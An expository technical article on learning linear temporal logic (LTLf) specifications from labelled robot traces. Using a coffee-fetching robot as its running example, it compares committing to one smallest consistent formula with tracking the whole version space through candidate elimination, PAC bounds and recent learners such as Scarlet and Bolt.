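# Keeping every temporal formula that fits the data, or committing to one

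## Temporal formulas, labelled traces and the set of formulas that fit

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events, such as that a robot must eventually reach a certain room, or must stay out of it until it has fetched something. Computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs, whose runs may never end. A variant called LTLf, or LTL on finite traces, is used for tasks that end, such as errands and plans. In LTLf, every formula is either true or false of a finite run.

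*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes two ways to obtain a formula. A person can state the rule, either in the logic itself or in something easier to use such as structured English, or a program can learn it from examples of good, and possibly bad, behaviour. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025), a survey of the learning methods, notes that they are motivated by how tedious and error-prone it is to write specifications by hand. However, many formulas usually fit a handful of examples, and these formulas classify runs the learner has not yet seen differently.

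### Propositions and traces

An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false at a given moment. A small example, about a robot that fetches coffee in an office building, needs only three. The proposition coffee is true when the robot picks up coffee, office is true when it is in the office, and wet is true when it is on a wet patch of floor.

A trace is a finite sequence of steps. Each step lists the propositions that are true at that point, and all others are false. In the trace {coffee}{wet}{office}, the robot picks up coffee, crosses a wet patch and enters the office. A step may list several propositions or none, so three propositions give eight possible steps and 8ⁿ traces of length n.

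The modeller chooses how to divide continuous movement into steps. Tumova and colleagues begin a new step whenever the set of true propositions changes, and mention sampling at fixed intervals as a common alternative. A robot that lingers at the coffee machine produces one {coffee} step under the first method and several under the second. This choice can change whether a rule about the very next step holds, but it doesn't affect rules built only from "eventually", "always" and "until".

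### The operators, and one trace worked through

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines the syntax and semantics of LTLf. The steps of a trace are numbered from 0. A proposition is true at step i if the step lists it, and "not" and "and" (written ∧) have their usual meanings. The temporal operators work as follows.

- X φ ("next") is true at step i if step i+1 exists and φ is true there.
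- F φ ("eventually") is true at step i if φ is true at step i or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") is true at step i if φ is true at step i and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, with j at or after i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula, or equivalently the formula accepts the trace, if the formula is true at step 0. X and U are the only temporal operators the logic needs, since F φ abbreviates true U φ and G φ abbreviates not F not φ. (De Giacomo and Vardi's informal gloss of U has its two arguments the wrong way round. Their formal clause is the one to trust.)

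The until operator requires its right-hand side to become true at some step. The formula (not-office U coffee) therefore rejects a run in which the robot never gets coffee, even if it never enters the office. It accepts a run in which coffee and office become true at the same step, since not-office has to hold only before that step.

The easiest way to evaluate a formula is backwards from the last step, because the value of each temporal operator at a step depends only on that step and the one after it. F φ is true at i if φ is true at i or F φ is true at i+1. Likewise φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at i, or if φ is true at i and φ U ψ is true at i+1. For {coffee}{wet}{office} this gives:

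| Formula | Step 0: {coffee} | Step 1: {wet} | Step 2: {office} |
|---|---|---|---|
| F coffee | true | false | false |
| F office | true | true | true |
| G not-wet | false | false | true |
| not-office U coffee | true | false | false |
| X office | false | true | false |

The row for (not-office U coffee) is filled in from the last step backwards. At step 2 there is no coffee and no later step, so the value is false. At step 1 there is no coffee and the robot is outside the office, so the value is the same as at step 2, false. At step 0 the robot picks up coffee, so the value is true. The column for step 0 gives the results for the whole trace, which satisfies F coffee, F office and (not-office U coffee), and violates G not-wet and X office. A program that fills in one row per subformula and one column per step does work proportional to the size of the formula times the length of the trace,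 so checking a formula against an example takes little computation.

At the end of the trace, LTLf differs from LTL on infinite runs. X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because no next step exists. Some authors add a "weak next" alongside this strong one, and it is always true at the last step. Notation varies, so anyone moving formulas between tools has to check which operator X denotes. *SAT-based Explicit LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (2018), a paper on deciding whether a formula has any satisfying trace, uses X for the strong operator and N for the weak one. In *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023), which defines a file format for specifications, plain X is weak and the strong operator is X[!].

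Nested operators can also lose their usual meaning on finite traces. Roboticists write G F kitchen for a patrol that keeps returning to the kitchen forever. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, G F φ and F G φ both require only that φ be true at the last step.

### Size, equivalence and entailment

The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, with a negated proposition counted as one node. G not-wet has size 2 and (not-office U coffee) has size 3. Roy and Huang (2026) use this measure in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, where the learner keeps every formula that fits. Neider and Roy instead count distinct subformulas, so a repeated part is counted only once. Their example, (p U G q) or X(G q), has size 6 by this count and 8 by the syntax tree. Since many learners look for the smallest formula, the choice of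 measure can change which formula they return.

Two formulas are equivalent if they accept exactly the same traces. If they are not equivalent, some trace satisfies one and violates the other, and is called a distinguishing trace for the pair. A formula φ entails ψ if ψ accepts every trace that φ accepts. When φ entails ψ and the two are not equivalent, φ is more specific and ψ more general. This ordering is partial. For example, F coffee and F office are incomparable, since the trace {coffee} satisfies only the first and {office} only the second. Deciding entailment is much harder than checking a trace. De Giacomo and Vardi state that it is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

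Whether two formulas are equivalent depends on which traces count. Roy and Huang admit the empty trace, which has no steps, and in one of their runs the learner returned F G a when the target was G F a. These formulas differ only on the empty trace. In what follows, a trace has at least one step, so the two are equivalent. A restricted environment makes more formulas equivalent. In the Taxi benchmark that Roy and Huang use, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and later deliver" agree on every feasible run, because the simulated taxi cannot deliver someone it has not picked up. For the coffee robot, any sequence of steps counts as possible.

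### Twelve rules for one robot

Suppose the robot's task rule is some conjunction of these four conditions:

- F coffee: the robot picks up coffee at some point.
- F office: it reaches the office at some point.
- G not-wet: it never touches a wet patch.
- (not-office U coffee): it picks up coffee, and does not enter the office before that.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) had already used this form in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* to infer rules for tasks such as setting a dinner table. Their candidates were conjunctions of the same three kinds of condition: things that must always hold, subtasks to complete, and orderings of the form (not-b U a).

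Each of the four conditions can be included or left out, which gives 16 conjunctions. The empty one, written "true", accepts every trace. Some of the 16 are equivalent, because the ordering condition (not-office U coffee) holds only if coffee eventually does. It therefore entails F coffee, and adding F coffee to a conjunction that already contains the ordering changes nothing. That leaves three possible requirements about coffee (none, F coffee, or the ordering), each with or without F office and with or without G not-wet, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 equivalence classes. The table gives the size of the smallest conjunction in each.

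| Other conditions | No coffee requirement | F coffee | not-office U coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 ("true") | 2 | 3 |
| F office | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| G not-wet | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| F office ∧ G not-wet | 5 | 8 | 9 |

No two cells are the same. For instance, the trace {office}{coffee} satisfies F coffee but not the ordering. Adding a condition to a conjunction never makes it more general, so "true" is the most general of the twelve rules and the conjunction of all four conditions is the most specific.

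### The sample and the version space

A sample is the set of traces seen so far, each labelled positive if the run was acceptable and negative if it was not. Three labelled traces are enough for the robot.

| Trace | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| {coffee}{office} | positive | The robot picked up coffee and went to the office. |
| {coffee}{wet}{office} | positive | It did the same but crossed a wet patch on the way. |
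| {coffee} | negative | It picked up coffee and stopped. |

A formula is consistent with the sample S if it is true on every positive trace and false on every negative one. The hypothesis class is the set of formulas the learner considers, here the 16 conjunctions. The version space V(S) is the set of all formulas in this class that are consistent with S. Mitchell (1977) introduced the idea in *Version Spaces* for Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. With no examples, V(S) is the whole class. Each new labelled trace removes the formulas that misclassify it, and a removed formula can return only if somebody retracts a label.

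The version space depends on the hypothesis class. The formula X true, which requires only that the run have a second step, fits all three of the robot's traces. It is not a plausible rule for delivering coffee, but it is excluded only because the class does not contain it. If the class has no limit, some formula always fits, provided no trace carries both labels. Neider and Roy sketch how to build one. For any positive and any negative trace, a chain of X operators can test the first step where the two differ, and combining these tests with "and" and "or" gives a formula that classifies the whole sample correctly but merely encodes the examples.

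With an unlimited class, it is also generally impossible to narrow the candidates to one formula with finitely many examples. In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*, ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) ask when a finite set of labelled examples leaves only one formula, up to equivalence, and find that over finite traces this is the exception. For any given n, a long enough trace with p only at the end separates F p from "p happens within the first n steps", but no finite set of finite traces does so for every n at once. This is true even when F and "and" are the only operators. When examples do single out a formula, they do so only within the class. Three labelled traces are enough to identify p ∧ X p among formulas built from X and "and" over the propositions p and q, but if "or" is also allowed, (p ∧ X p) or q fits the same three traces.

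If the class of formulas is finite, narrowing it down does not go on forever, because a finite number of well-chosen traces can separate any finite set of inequivalent formulas. But the learner usually has to act before it has seen enough traces to separate them all.

### One formula or all of them

When V(S) contains formulas that are not equivalent, the learner can commit to one of them, typically a smallest one, and use it as the task rule. This gives a planner or a human reader a single definite rule, but it discards the other consistent formulas and any record that they existed. The learner can instead keep all of V(S), either as an explicit list or through its most specific and most general members. It can then identify which new runs every remaining formula accepts and which only some accept, and ask about the latter. However, it has to store and reason about a set that may be very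 large, and it needs a policy for acting when the formulas conflict.

The choice matters most when all the examples are demonstrations, meaning runs by someone doing the task correctly. Demonstrations are all positive examples, and "true" accepts every trace, so no number of them can rule it out. They can't rule out other overly general rules either, because if a formula accepts all the demonstrations, so does every formula it entails. A learner that commits to the smallest consistent formula will therefore return "true" whenever the class contains it, and a robot using that formula would treat any behavior as acceptable.

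Negative examples would fix this, but they can be hard to obtain. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, give the examples of medical devices and self-driving cars, where collecting bad runs could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. They also cite Gold's 1967 result that LTLf formulas cannot in general be identified exactly from positive examples alone, even in the limit of ever more data. Their method bounds the size of the formula and looks for one that accepts all the demonstrations. No other formula within the bound may accept all the demonstrations and strictly fewer traces overall. The size bound keeps the search from ending at a formula that accepts only the demonstrations. Several incomparable formulas within the bound may qualify, and the method returns one.

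Other methods weight the candidates. In Shah and colleagues' model, each condition in a conjunction doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the whole conjunction. Before the prior is applied, a rule with three conditions therefore gains a factor of 8 over "true" with each demonstration that satisfies it, or 512 after three demonstrations. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) compare how often the demonstrator satisfies a rule with how often random actions would. Both rates are 100 per cent for "true", so it scores zero. A rule scores well if the demonstrator always satisfies it and random actions rarely do.

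These preferences are sensible, and a robot that has only demonstrations needs one of them. But they rest on assumptions about the demonstrator or about what rules are like, which the labels don't provide. They make the formula "True" improbable, but it remains consistent with the demonstrations. A single negative trace, such as the robot's {coffee} run, rules it out.

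## Inferring a single formula and what the choice leaves out

A negative trace can rule out "true", and a learner that looks for the smallest consistent formula then has to find something more informative. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) gave one of the first methods for finding such a formula in all of LTL without a template from the user. Neider and Roy describe several later learners built on that method's encoding.

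### Searching by size

The method tries the sizes n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n, it builds a formula of propositional logic, which has true-or-false variables and no temporal operators. This propositional formula has a solution exactly when some LTL formula of size n is consistent with the sample. A program called a SAT solver then finds a solution or proves that none exists. If none exists, the method moves on to n + 1. Otherwise, it converts the solution into an LTL formula and stops. No smaller formula fits the sample, since the solver has already ruled out every smaller size. The search always ends unless some trace has both labels.

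The propositional formula describes an unknown syntax tree with n nodes, in which repeated parts appear only once. The nodes have numbers, each child has a lower number than its parent, and the root is node n. There are four kinds of variable:

- x(i, λ) is true if node i carries the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator.
- l(i, j) is true if node j is the left child, or only child, of node i.
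- r(i, j) is true if node j is the right child of node i.
- y(i, t), with a separate copy for each trace, is true if the subformula rooted at node i is true at step t of that trace.

Some constraints make the x, l and r variables describe a well-formed formula. Every node has exactly one label, every node after the first has exactly one left and one right child, and node 1 is a proposition. The encoding ignores the right child of any node whose operator takes one argument. Other constraints tie the y variables to the meaning of the labels. For instance, if node i is an "or" with children j and k, then y(i, t) must be true exactly when y(j, t) or y(k, t) is. The solver fills in a table of truth values, with one row per subformula and one column per step, while choosing which subformula each row represents. Finally, y(n, 0) must be true for every positive trace and false for every negative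 one.

For the robot's three traces and n = 2, this takes 36 variables. Labels use 22 (two nodes, each with three propositions and eight operators), children use 2, and truth values use 12 (two nodes at six steps). One solution labels node 1 "office" and node 2 "F". On {coffee}{wet}{office}, node 1 is false at the first two steps and true at the third, and node 2 is true at all three. On {coffee}, both nodes are false, so the formula rejects this negative trace as required.

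Neider and Gavran worked with infinite runs that end in a repeating loop. Roy and colleagues give the constraints for finite traces, where X φ has to be false at the last step. Their printed constraint mistakenly makes φ false at that step instead of X φ. Implementing it as printed would exclude formulas that fit, such as X not-coffee on the robot's sample, because not-coffee is true at the end of {coffee}{office}.

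### Three smallest formulas for one sample

Several inequivalent formulas can share the smallest size. Neider and Gavran acknowledge this but set no preference among them, leaving the matter to future work. Their algorithm accepts any solution the solver finds ("any model is sufficient") and returns the formula it encodes.

The robot's sample is small enough to work through by hand. A negated proposition counts as one node here. All three traces begin with the same step, {coffee}, so a formula of size 1, which depends only on that step, cannot separate the positive traces from the negative one. A formula of size 2 applies X, F or G to coffee, office, wet or the negation of one of these, which makes 18 candidates.

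Each of the six G formulas rejects at least one positive trace. Among the F formulas, F coffee, F not-office and F not-wet accept the negative trace, and F wet rejects the positive trace {coffee}{office}, which leaves F office and F not-coffee. Among the X formulas, only X not-coffee accepts both positive traces, because their second steps are {office} and {wet}. Exactly three formulas fit the data, but they classify some new traces differently.

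| Formula | What it requires | {coffee}{wet} | {coffee}{coffee}{office} | {wet}{office} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F office | The robot reaches the office at some point. | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| F not-coffee | At some step the robot is not picking up coffee. | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| X not-coffee | There is a second step, and the robot is not picking up coffee then. | accepts | rejects | accepts |

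In the trace {coffee}{wet}, the robot stops on a wet patch with the coffee. The trace {coffee}{coffee}{office} could come from a good run in which the robot lingered at the machine and the modeller sampled at fixed intervals. The three formulas give the same result on {wet}{office}, but that result is probably wrong because the robot arrives without coffee. No example shows a run without coffee, so a small formula can fit the sample without requiring it.

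The tie also depends on how size is counted. If the constant "true" may be a leaf of size 1, X true is a fourth formula in the tie. Neider and Gavran count "not" as a separate node, which gives F not-coffee and X not-coffee size 3 and leaves F office as the only smallest formula, without any new evidence about the robot's task.

Restricting the hypothesis class to twelve rules narrows the choice but still leaves three that fit the data. Of the four conditions behind the rules, only F office is false on the negative trace {coffee}, so every consistent rule must include it. None can include G not-wet, because a positive trace crosses a wet patch. The remaining rules are: F office, F office ∧ F coffee, and F office ∧ (not-office U coffee). The smallest is F office, which a robot can satisfy by going straight to the office without coffee, whereas the other two require coffee.

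A solver can find more solutions when given constraints that exclude the ones it has already found, so the same encoding can also be used to collect the whole version space. Most later work instead tried to find one formula faster.

### How later learners choose

Neider and Gavran found that their solver-based search often ran out of time on samples with more than about 2,000 steps in total. Their second algorithm runs the search only on small random subsets of the examples. It repeats this until it has found, for every pair of a positive and a negative trace, a formula that separates them. A standard decision-tree learner then combines these formulas into one that classifies the whole sample. With the best settings, the algorithm finished all 192 test samples. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the smallest ones, though about 70 per cent were the same size. The final formula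 depends on the random subsets and on how the tree learner splits the data.

*A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) presents Scarlet, a program that builds formulas from patterns that fix the order of events, such as "p, and at some later point q". Scarlet combines promising patterns with "and" and "or", ranking them by the number of traces they classify correctly, divided by the square root of their size plus one. It stores the first consistent formula it finds and replaces it only with a strictly smaller one, so among formulas of equal size it keeps the one it found first. The algorithm is "anytime" because a user can interrupt it and still get the best formula so far. Scarlet has no until operator, so it cannot return (not-office U coffee) in that form.

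The running example in Raha and colleagues shows how provisional such a formula can be. A robot should visit an office and then a rubbish container. Given one positive trace with this order and one negative trace with the order reversed, the formula "office, then later container" fits. In two more negative traces, the robot keeps the order but crosses a wet area, so the formula must also include "never enter the wet area". The longer formula already fitted the first two traces, but a learner that prefers small formulas would have chosen the shorter one.

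Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024), in *LTL learning on GPUs*, present a program that enumerates formulas in order of cost on a graphics processor and stops at the first one that fits. They report that it handles at least 2,048 times as many traces as earlier learners and runs on average at least 46 times faster. To achieve this, they gave up the guarantee of a smallest formula, because the program splits large samples into parts and randomly discards some intermediate formulas. The user sets the cost of each operator, which can determine the result. If everything costs 1, the search on the robot's sample stops at F office, which costs 2. If F costs 3 instead, F office costs 4, and the search stops earlier, at X not-coffee, which costs 3. Setting costs makes the preference between formulas explicit rather than leaving it to accidents of the solver, but the user has to know which operators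 the task is likely to need.

*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents Bolt, a program that enumerates all formulas up to size 8. If none fits, it combines them with "and" and "or", keeping the 100 best combinations of each size. To save memory, it merges formulas that have the same truth value at every step of every trace in the sample. On the robot's sample, this merges F office with F not-coffee, which agree at all six steps but mean different things. The merging is harmless if the goal is a single formula that fits, but a program that has to keep the version space can't discard the merged formulas.

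Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt with Scarlet and with the GPU learner, allowing 60 seconds per task. The size ratio in the table is the size of the returned formula divided by the size of the shortest one any tool found. Times and ratios are averages over the tasks each learner solved.

| Tasks | Learner | Solved | Average time | Average size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15,595 | Scarlet | 11,468 | 4.21 s | 1.15 |
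| All 15,595 | Bolt | 14,374 | 2.05 s | 1.01 |
| The 11,038 that the GPU learner can run | GPU learner | 10,948 | 2.48 s | 1.09 |
| The 11,038 that the GPU learner can run | Bolt | 10,259 | 2.56 s | 1.02 |

Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70 per cent of the tasks. The gap was widest on tasks with one positive trace and many negative traces that differ from it in only a few places, where Bolt solved 304 of 500 and Scarlet solved 3. Scarlet did better on plain conjunctions such as F a ∧ F b ∧ F c, solving 1,304 of 1,800 tasks to Bolt's 1,082, which matters to anyone whose rules look like the coffee robot's. The GPU learner solved more tasks than Bolt, but it ran on parallel hardware and can't handle traces of 64 steps or more. It also uses fewer operators, and Bathie and colleagues warn that this makes its formula sizes hard to compare.

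These benchmarks measure how quickly a learner finds a consistent formula and how small that formula is, but not whether it agrees with the formula that generated the traces, even though the generating formula is known for most tasks. On the robot's sample, F office, F not-coffee and X not-coffee would score equally well.

When all the examples are positive, the program of Roy and colleagues starts from the formula "true" and works towards a most specific formula within its size bound. At each step, it uses a solver to find a formula within the bound that accepts every demonstration and rejects some trace that the current formula accepts. If the new formula is more specific than the current one, the program keeps the new one instead. Otherwise, it finds a trace that the new formula accepts and the current one rejects, and adds that trace to the sample as an artificial negative example. This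 rules out the new formula but no formula more specific than the current one, since all of those reject the trace too. The program stops when the solver can't find another formula.

With a size bound of 2, the robot's two positive traces leave five most specific formulas to choose from, none of which implies another: coffee, not-office, not-wet, X not-coffee and F office. The first three concern only the opening step.

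Roy and colleagues also tested their method on twelve known formulas, generating 10,000 positive traces from each. For speed, they considered only distinguishing traces of up to eight steps, so the result is not guaranteed to be most specific. The learned formula was at least as specific as the formula that generated the data in five of the twelve cases, compared with three for a slower variant.

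### What a single rule is good for

Even so, one good reason to want a single formula is that a person can read it. Neider and Gavran tried their method on the leader-election protocol of Apache Zookeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. They took 20 runs in which the servers committed to different leaders and 20 in which they agreed. The learner returned a formula of the form (not-p U q), meaning that server 1 had received no message from server 2 before it committed to a leader. This led an engineer directly to the cause, whereas a list of a thousand consistent formulas would hardly have worked as an explanation. All 40 runs were reorderings of two schedules, so the formula explains the difference between those two and may not cover other failures.

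A single formula is also easier to check. An engineer can compare it with a written requirement, or use a model checker to test whether every run of a system satisfies it. One correctly labelled trace that it misclassifies is enough to show it's wrong.

Planners also usually take one goal. Many tools first translate an LTLf formula into a finite automaton, which reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it at the end. The number of states can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, as Roy and colleagues note, so a small formula helps here too.

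These are reasons to have one formula, and perhaps a short one, but they don't make that formula more likely to be right. Neider and Gavran justify their preference for small formulas by readability. An argument from accuracy exists too, and it is much older. Haussler, in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (1986), studied rules that are conjunctions of conditions, as the coffee robot's are, though without the temporal operators. For a learner that returns the most specific consistent conjunction, Haussler's bound on the number of examples needed grows at least linearly with the number of attributes that might appear in the rule. For a learner that returns the shortest one, it grows only logarithmically. There are fewer short rules than long ones, so it is less likely that a bad one fits the data by luck. (Finding the shortest rule is computationally hard, a problem that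 LTLf learners share.)

### How many traces make any consistent formula safe

For a finite hypothesis class H, a short calculation shows how much data is needed to rule out formulas that fit only by chance. Suppose that some formula in H is the true rule, each trace is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution, and the labels are correct. A formula's error is the probability that it misclassifies a new trace from the same distribution.

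Take a formula whose error is greater than ε. It classifies one random trace correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent traces with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad formulas. The probability that at least one of them fits all m traces is therefore at most |H| e^(−εm). Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

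m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With this many traces, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every consistent formula in H has error at most ε. Haussler proves a similar guarantee using a different measure of the class's richness that also works for some infinite classes.

For a class of 5.1 million formulas with ε = δ = 0.05, ln |H| is about 15.44 and ln(1/δ) about 3.00, so the bound is 18.44 / 0.05, or 369 traces. For the twelve rules, the bound is 110 traces. A class 425,000 times as large needs a little over three times as much data because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class size.

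The guarantee covers all consistent formulas at once, so it holds however the learner picks among them. If two formulas each err on at most 5 per cent of new traces, they disagree on at most 10 per cent. Committing to one formula is therefore reasonable for someone who has several hundred independent labelled traces and will use the formula to classify more traces of the same kind. It then matters little which of several smallest formulas the learner picks, and a learner with no guarantee about size is also fine as long as its formula stays within H.

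### Where the bound stops helping

The coffee robot has three traces, and putting m = 3 into the bound for the twelve rules gives ε = 1.83. No error can exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. A formula that fits three traces may be correct, but the fit alone is weak evidence for it.

More traces don't help if they come from the wrong distribution. Demonstrations are hand-picked, and if they are the only data, the bound covers only successful runs, on which the formula "true" has zero error. The guarantee holds, but it doesn't help recognise a bad run. Hand-picked examples can teach more than random ones if the teacher chooses traces that distinguish between the likely rules, but the bound doesn't reflect this because it is calculated for random draws.

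A change in the environment causes a similar problem. Suppose the coffee machine stands in front of the only door to the office, and the robot always picks up coffee as it passes. F office and F office ∧ (not-office U coffee) then agree on every run that occurs, so no number of traces can separate them. If somebody moves the machine to another floor, runs like {wet}{office} become possible, and the two rules give opposite answers on them. The earlier guarantee doesn't carry over to the new layout, and a learner that committed to F office has no record that the stricter rule fitted the data equally well.

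Using the formula to plan can cause the same kind of shift even if the building does not change. The traces in the sample record what the robot or its demonstrator did before. A planner searches for a run that the formula accepts, usually the one that takes the least effort. F not-coffee accepts a one-step run in which the robot does nothing. If idle runs are rare in the data, a formula that wrongly accepts them can still have an error below 5 per cent, but a planner that minimises effort would choose an idle run every time.

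## Tracking the most specific and most general formulas

A learner that commits to F office loses track of the two stricter rules that fitted the robot's traces equally well. To remember them, it doesn't have to store every consistent formula. Entailment orders formulas from specific to general, so the learner can store just the two ends of the version space: the set S of its most specific members and the set G of its most general ones. (S is the usual name for this set. It has nothing to do with the sample, which had the same letter earlier.)

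In 1977 Mitchell introduced candidate elimination, the algorithm that updates S and G, and he described it more fully in 1982. It takes labelled examples one at a time and finds every consistent rule in the class without backtracking.

### What each label does

At the start, S contains the most specific formulas in the hypothesis class and G contains the most general. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, starts with "false" in S and "true" in G. The robot's twelve rules include "true" but not "false", so for the robot S starts with the conjunction of all four conditions.

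A positive trace has three effects:

1. The learner removes from G every formula that rejects the trace. Nothing takes its place, since any more specific formula would reject the trace too.
2. It replaces each formula in S that rejects the trace with its minimal generalisations. These are the most specific formulas in the class that accept the trace and that the old formula entails. The learner keeps only those that entail some member of G, because any other would accept a known negative trace.
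3. It removes from S any formula that is more general than another formula in S.

The learner handles a negative trace in the same way, with the roles of S and G swapped. It removes from S every formula that accepts the trace. It replaces each formula in G that accepts the trace with its minimal specialisations, keeping only those that some member of S entails. It then removes from G any formula that is more specific than another formula in G.

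For conjunctions, both operations are simple edits. To generalise, the learner writes out all the conditions in the formula and deletes those that the positive trace violates. To specialise, it adds one condition that the negative trace violates. If there are several such conditions, each gives a different candidate, so a negative trace can split G. Suppose the robot's two good runs are followed by a bad one that lasts a single step, in which nothing happens. This run violates F coffee, F office and the ordering condition, and the learner can't tell from the label which of them mattered. G becomes {F coffee, F office}. The ordering condition doesn't appear because it is more specific than F coffee. The robot's actual negative trace, {coffee}, is more informative because it violates only F office.

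LTLf formulas in general have no such shortcut. Adding an operator to a formula can make it more general, more specific or neither, so the learner has to search the class for minimal generalisations and compare the candidates by entailment, which is PSPACE-complete. Roy and colleagues' method for demonstrations searches this way for one member of S. The learner of Roy and Huang stores the consistent formulas as a list instead of tracking boundaries, and deletes the ones that each new label rules out.

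### Why the two ends are enough

In a finite class, S and G determine the whole version space. A formula h in the class is consistent with the sample exactly when some s in S entails h and h entails some g in G.

Suppose first that h lies between s and g in this way. Since s accepts every positive trace and entails h, h accepts every positive trace. Since g accepts every trace that h accepts, and g rejects every negative trace, h rejects every negative trace. Therefore h is consistent.

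Now suppose that h is consistent. If h is not one of the most specific members of the version space, some consistent formula accepts only some of the traces that h accepts. We can repeat this step from that formula, and no formula can come up twice because each accepts fewer traces than the last. Since the class is finite, the process ends at a member of S that entails h. The same argument in the other direction ends at a member of G that h entails.

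Only the second half needs the class to be finite. Consider the infinite class of rules "coffee within the first n steps", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. They all fit the single positive trace {coffee}, and each is more general than the one before, so there is no most general rule and G is empty. F coffee would be an upper bound, but it isn't in the class. Some infinite classes do have usable boundaries. *The Common Order-Theoretic Structure of Version Spaces and ATMS's* (Gunter, Ngair and colleagues, 1990) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for finite boundary sets to represent every version space that finitely many observations can produce. It treats a version space as a convex set, meaning a set that contains everything between any two of its members.

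How much space the boundaries save depends on the class. Among formulas of size at most 2, excluding the constant "true", nine accept both of the robot's good runs. The five most specific ones, found earlier, make up S. G also has five members (F coffee, F not-office, F not-wet, F not-coffee and F office), and F office is in both sets. Storing the boundaries therefore means storing all nine formulas, one of them twice. In other classes, the boundaries can be exponentially large or not exist at all. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh et al., 1997) addresses this problem by doing without them.

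### The coffee robot, one trace at a time

The twelve rules are a much better case, with one formula each in S and G throughout. The last column counts equivalence classes. In the final trace, which is new, the robot goes to the office before fetching the coffee.

| Trace | Label | S | G | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | F office ∧ G not-wet ∧ (not-office U coffee) | true | 12 |
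| {coffee}{office} | positive | F office ∧ G not-wet ∧ (not-office U coffee) | true | 12 |
| {coffee}{wet}{office} | positive | F office ∧ (not-office U coffee) | true | 6 |
| {coffee} | negative | F office ∧ (not-office U coffee) | F office | 3 |
| {office}{coffee} | negative | F office ∧ (not-office U coffee) | F office ∧ (not-office U coffee) | 1 |

The first good run satisfies all four conditions, so even the strictest of the twelve rules accepts it and the learner has nothing to change. The second good run crosses a wet patch, so the formula in S rejects it. The smallest repair is to delete G not-wet. This halves the version space, because each remaining combination of the other conditions appeared once with G not-wet and once without.

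G first changes at the first bad run, {coffee}. "True" accepts this run, so the learner has to make the formula more specific by adding a condition that the run violates, and F office is the only one. The only rule between the boundaries is F office ∧ F coffee, so three rules remain, counting the boundaries.

The second bad run, {office}{coffee}, separates these three. F office and F office ∧ F coffee both accept it, because both events occur. Adding F coffee to F office would not be enough, so the learner has to add the ordering. S and G are now the same, and one rule is left.

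The learner would have reached the same rule if the traces had come in any other order, because the version space contains the rules that classify every trace correctly. Each label removes the rules that get that trace wrong, and the updates then give the exact boundaries of what remains. Starting from 12 rules, the four traces leave 12, 6, 3 and 1 in the original order and 4, 2, 1 and 1 in reverse, but the final rule is the same. A learner that guesses one formula and revises it when it fails may well end up with a formula that depends on the order.

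Two learners can also combine their results without exchanging traces. Suppose one robot has seen the two good runs and another, using the same twelve rules, has seen only the bad run {coffee}. The first robot has S = F office ∧ (not-office U coffee) and G = "true". The second still has all four conditions in S, but its G is F office. A rule that fits the runs both robots saw must lie between each robot's S and G. This leaves the same three rules that one robot would have after seeing all three runs.

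The updates use only S, G and the new trace, so in principle the learner can throw away old traces. It is safer to keep them, because if somebody later retracts a label, the learner can't work out which rules to restore from S and G alone.

### Classifying a run the learner has not seen

The learner can also use the boundaries to check whether the remaining formulas agree about a new trace. If every formula in S accepts the trace, so does every formula in the version space, because each one follows from some member of S. If every formula in G rejects it, so does every formula in the version space, because each one entails some member of G. Otherwise, at least one remaining formula accepts the trace and at least one rejects it, so the trace is undetermined. The learner only needs to evaluate the formulas in S and G on the trace, without any entailment tests.

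After three labels, the robot can classify some new runs with certainty, provided that the labels are correct and the true rule is among the twelve. The formula in S accepts {wet}{coffee}{office}, so all three remaining rules accept it. F office rejects {coffee}{wet}, so all three reject it. Other runs are undetermined because the remaining rules disagree. If the robot arrives without coffee, {wet}{office}, F office accepts the run and the other two rules reject it. If it goes back for the coffee it forgot, {office}{coffee}{office}, only the strictest rule rejects the run. A robot that must act before it gets more labels needs a policy for undetermined runs.

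With three propositions there are 8 traces of one step, 64 of two steps and 512 of three, or 584 in all. The next table divides them up after each label to show how much each label contributes.

| After the trace | All remaining rules accept | All remaining rules reject | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 43 | 0 | 541 |
| {coffee}{office}, positive | 43 | 0 | 541 |
| {coffee}{wet}{office}, positive | 310 | 0 | 274 |
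| {coffee}, negative | 310 | 84 | 190 |
| {office}{coffee}, negative | 310 | 274 | 0 |

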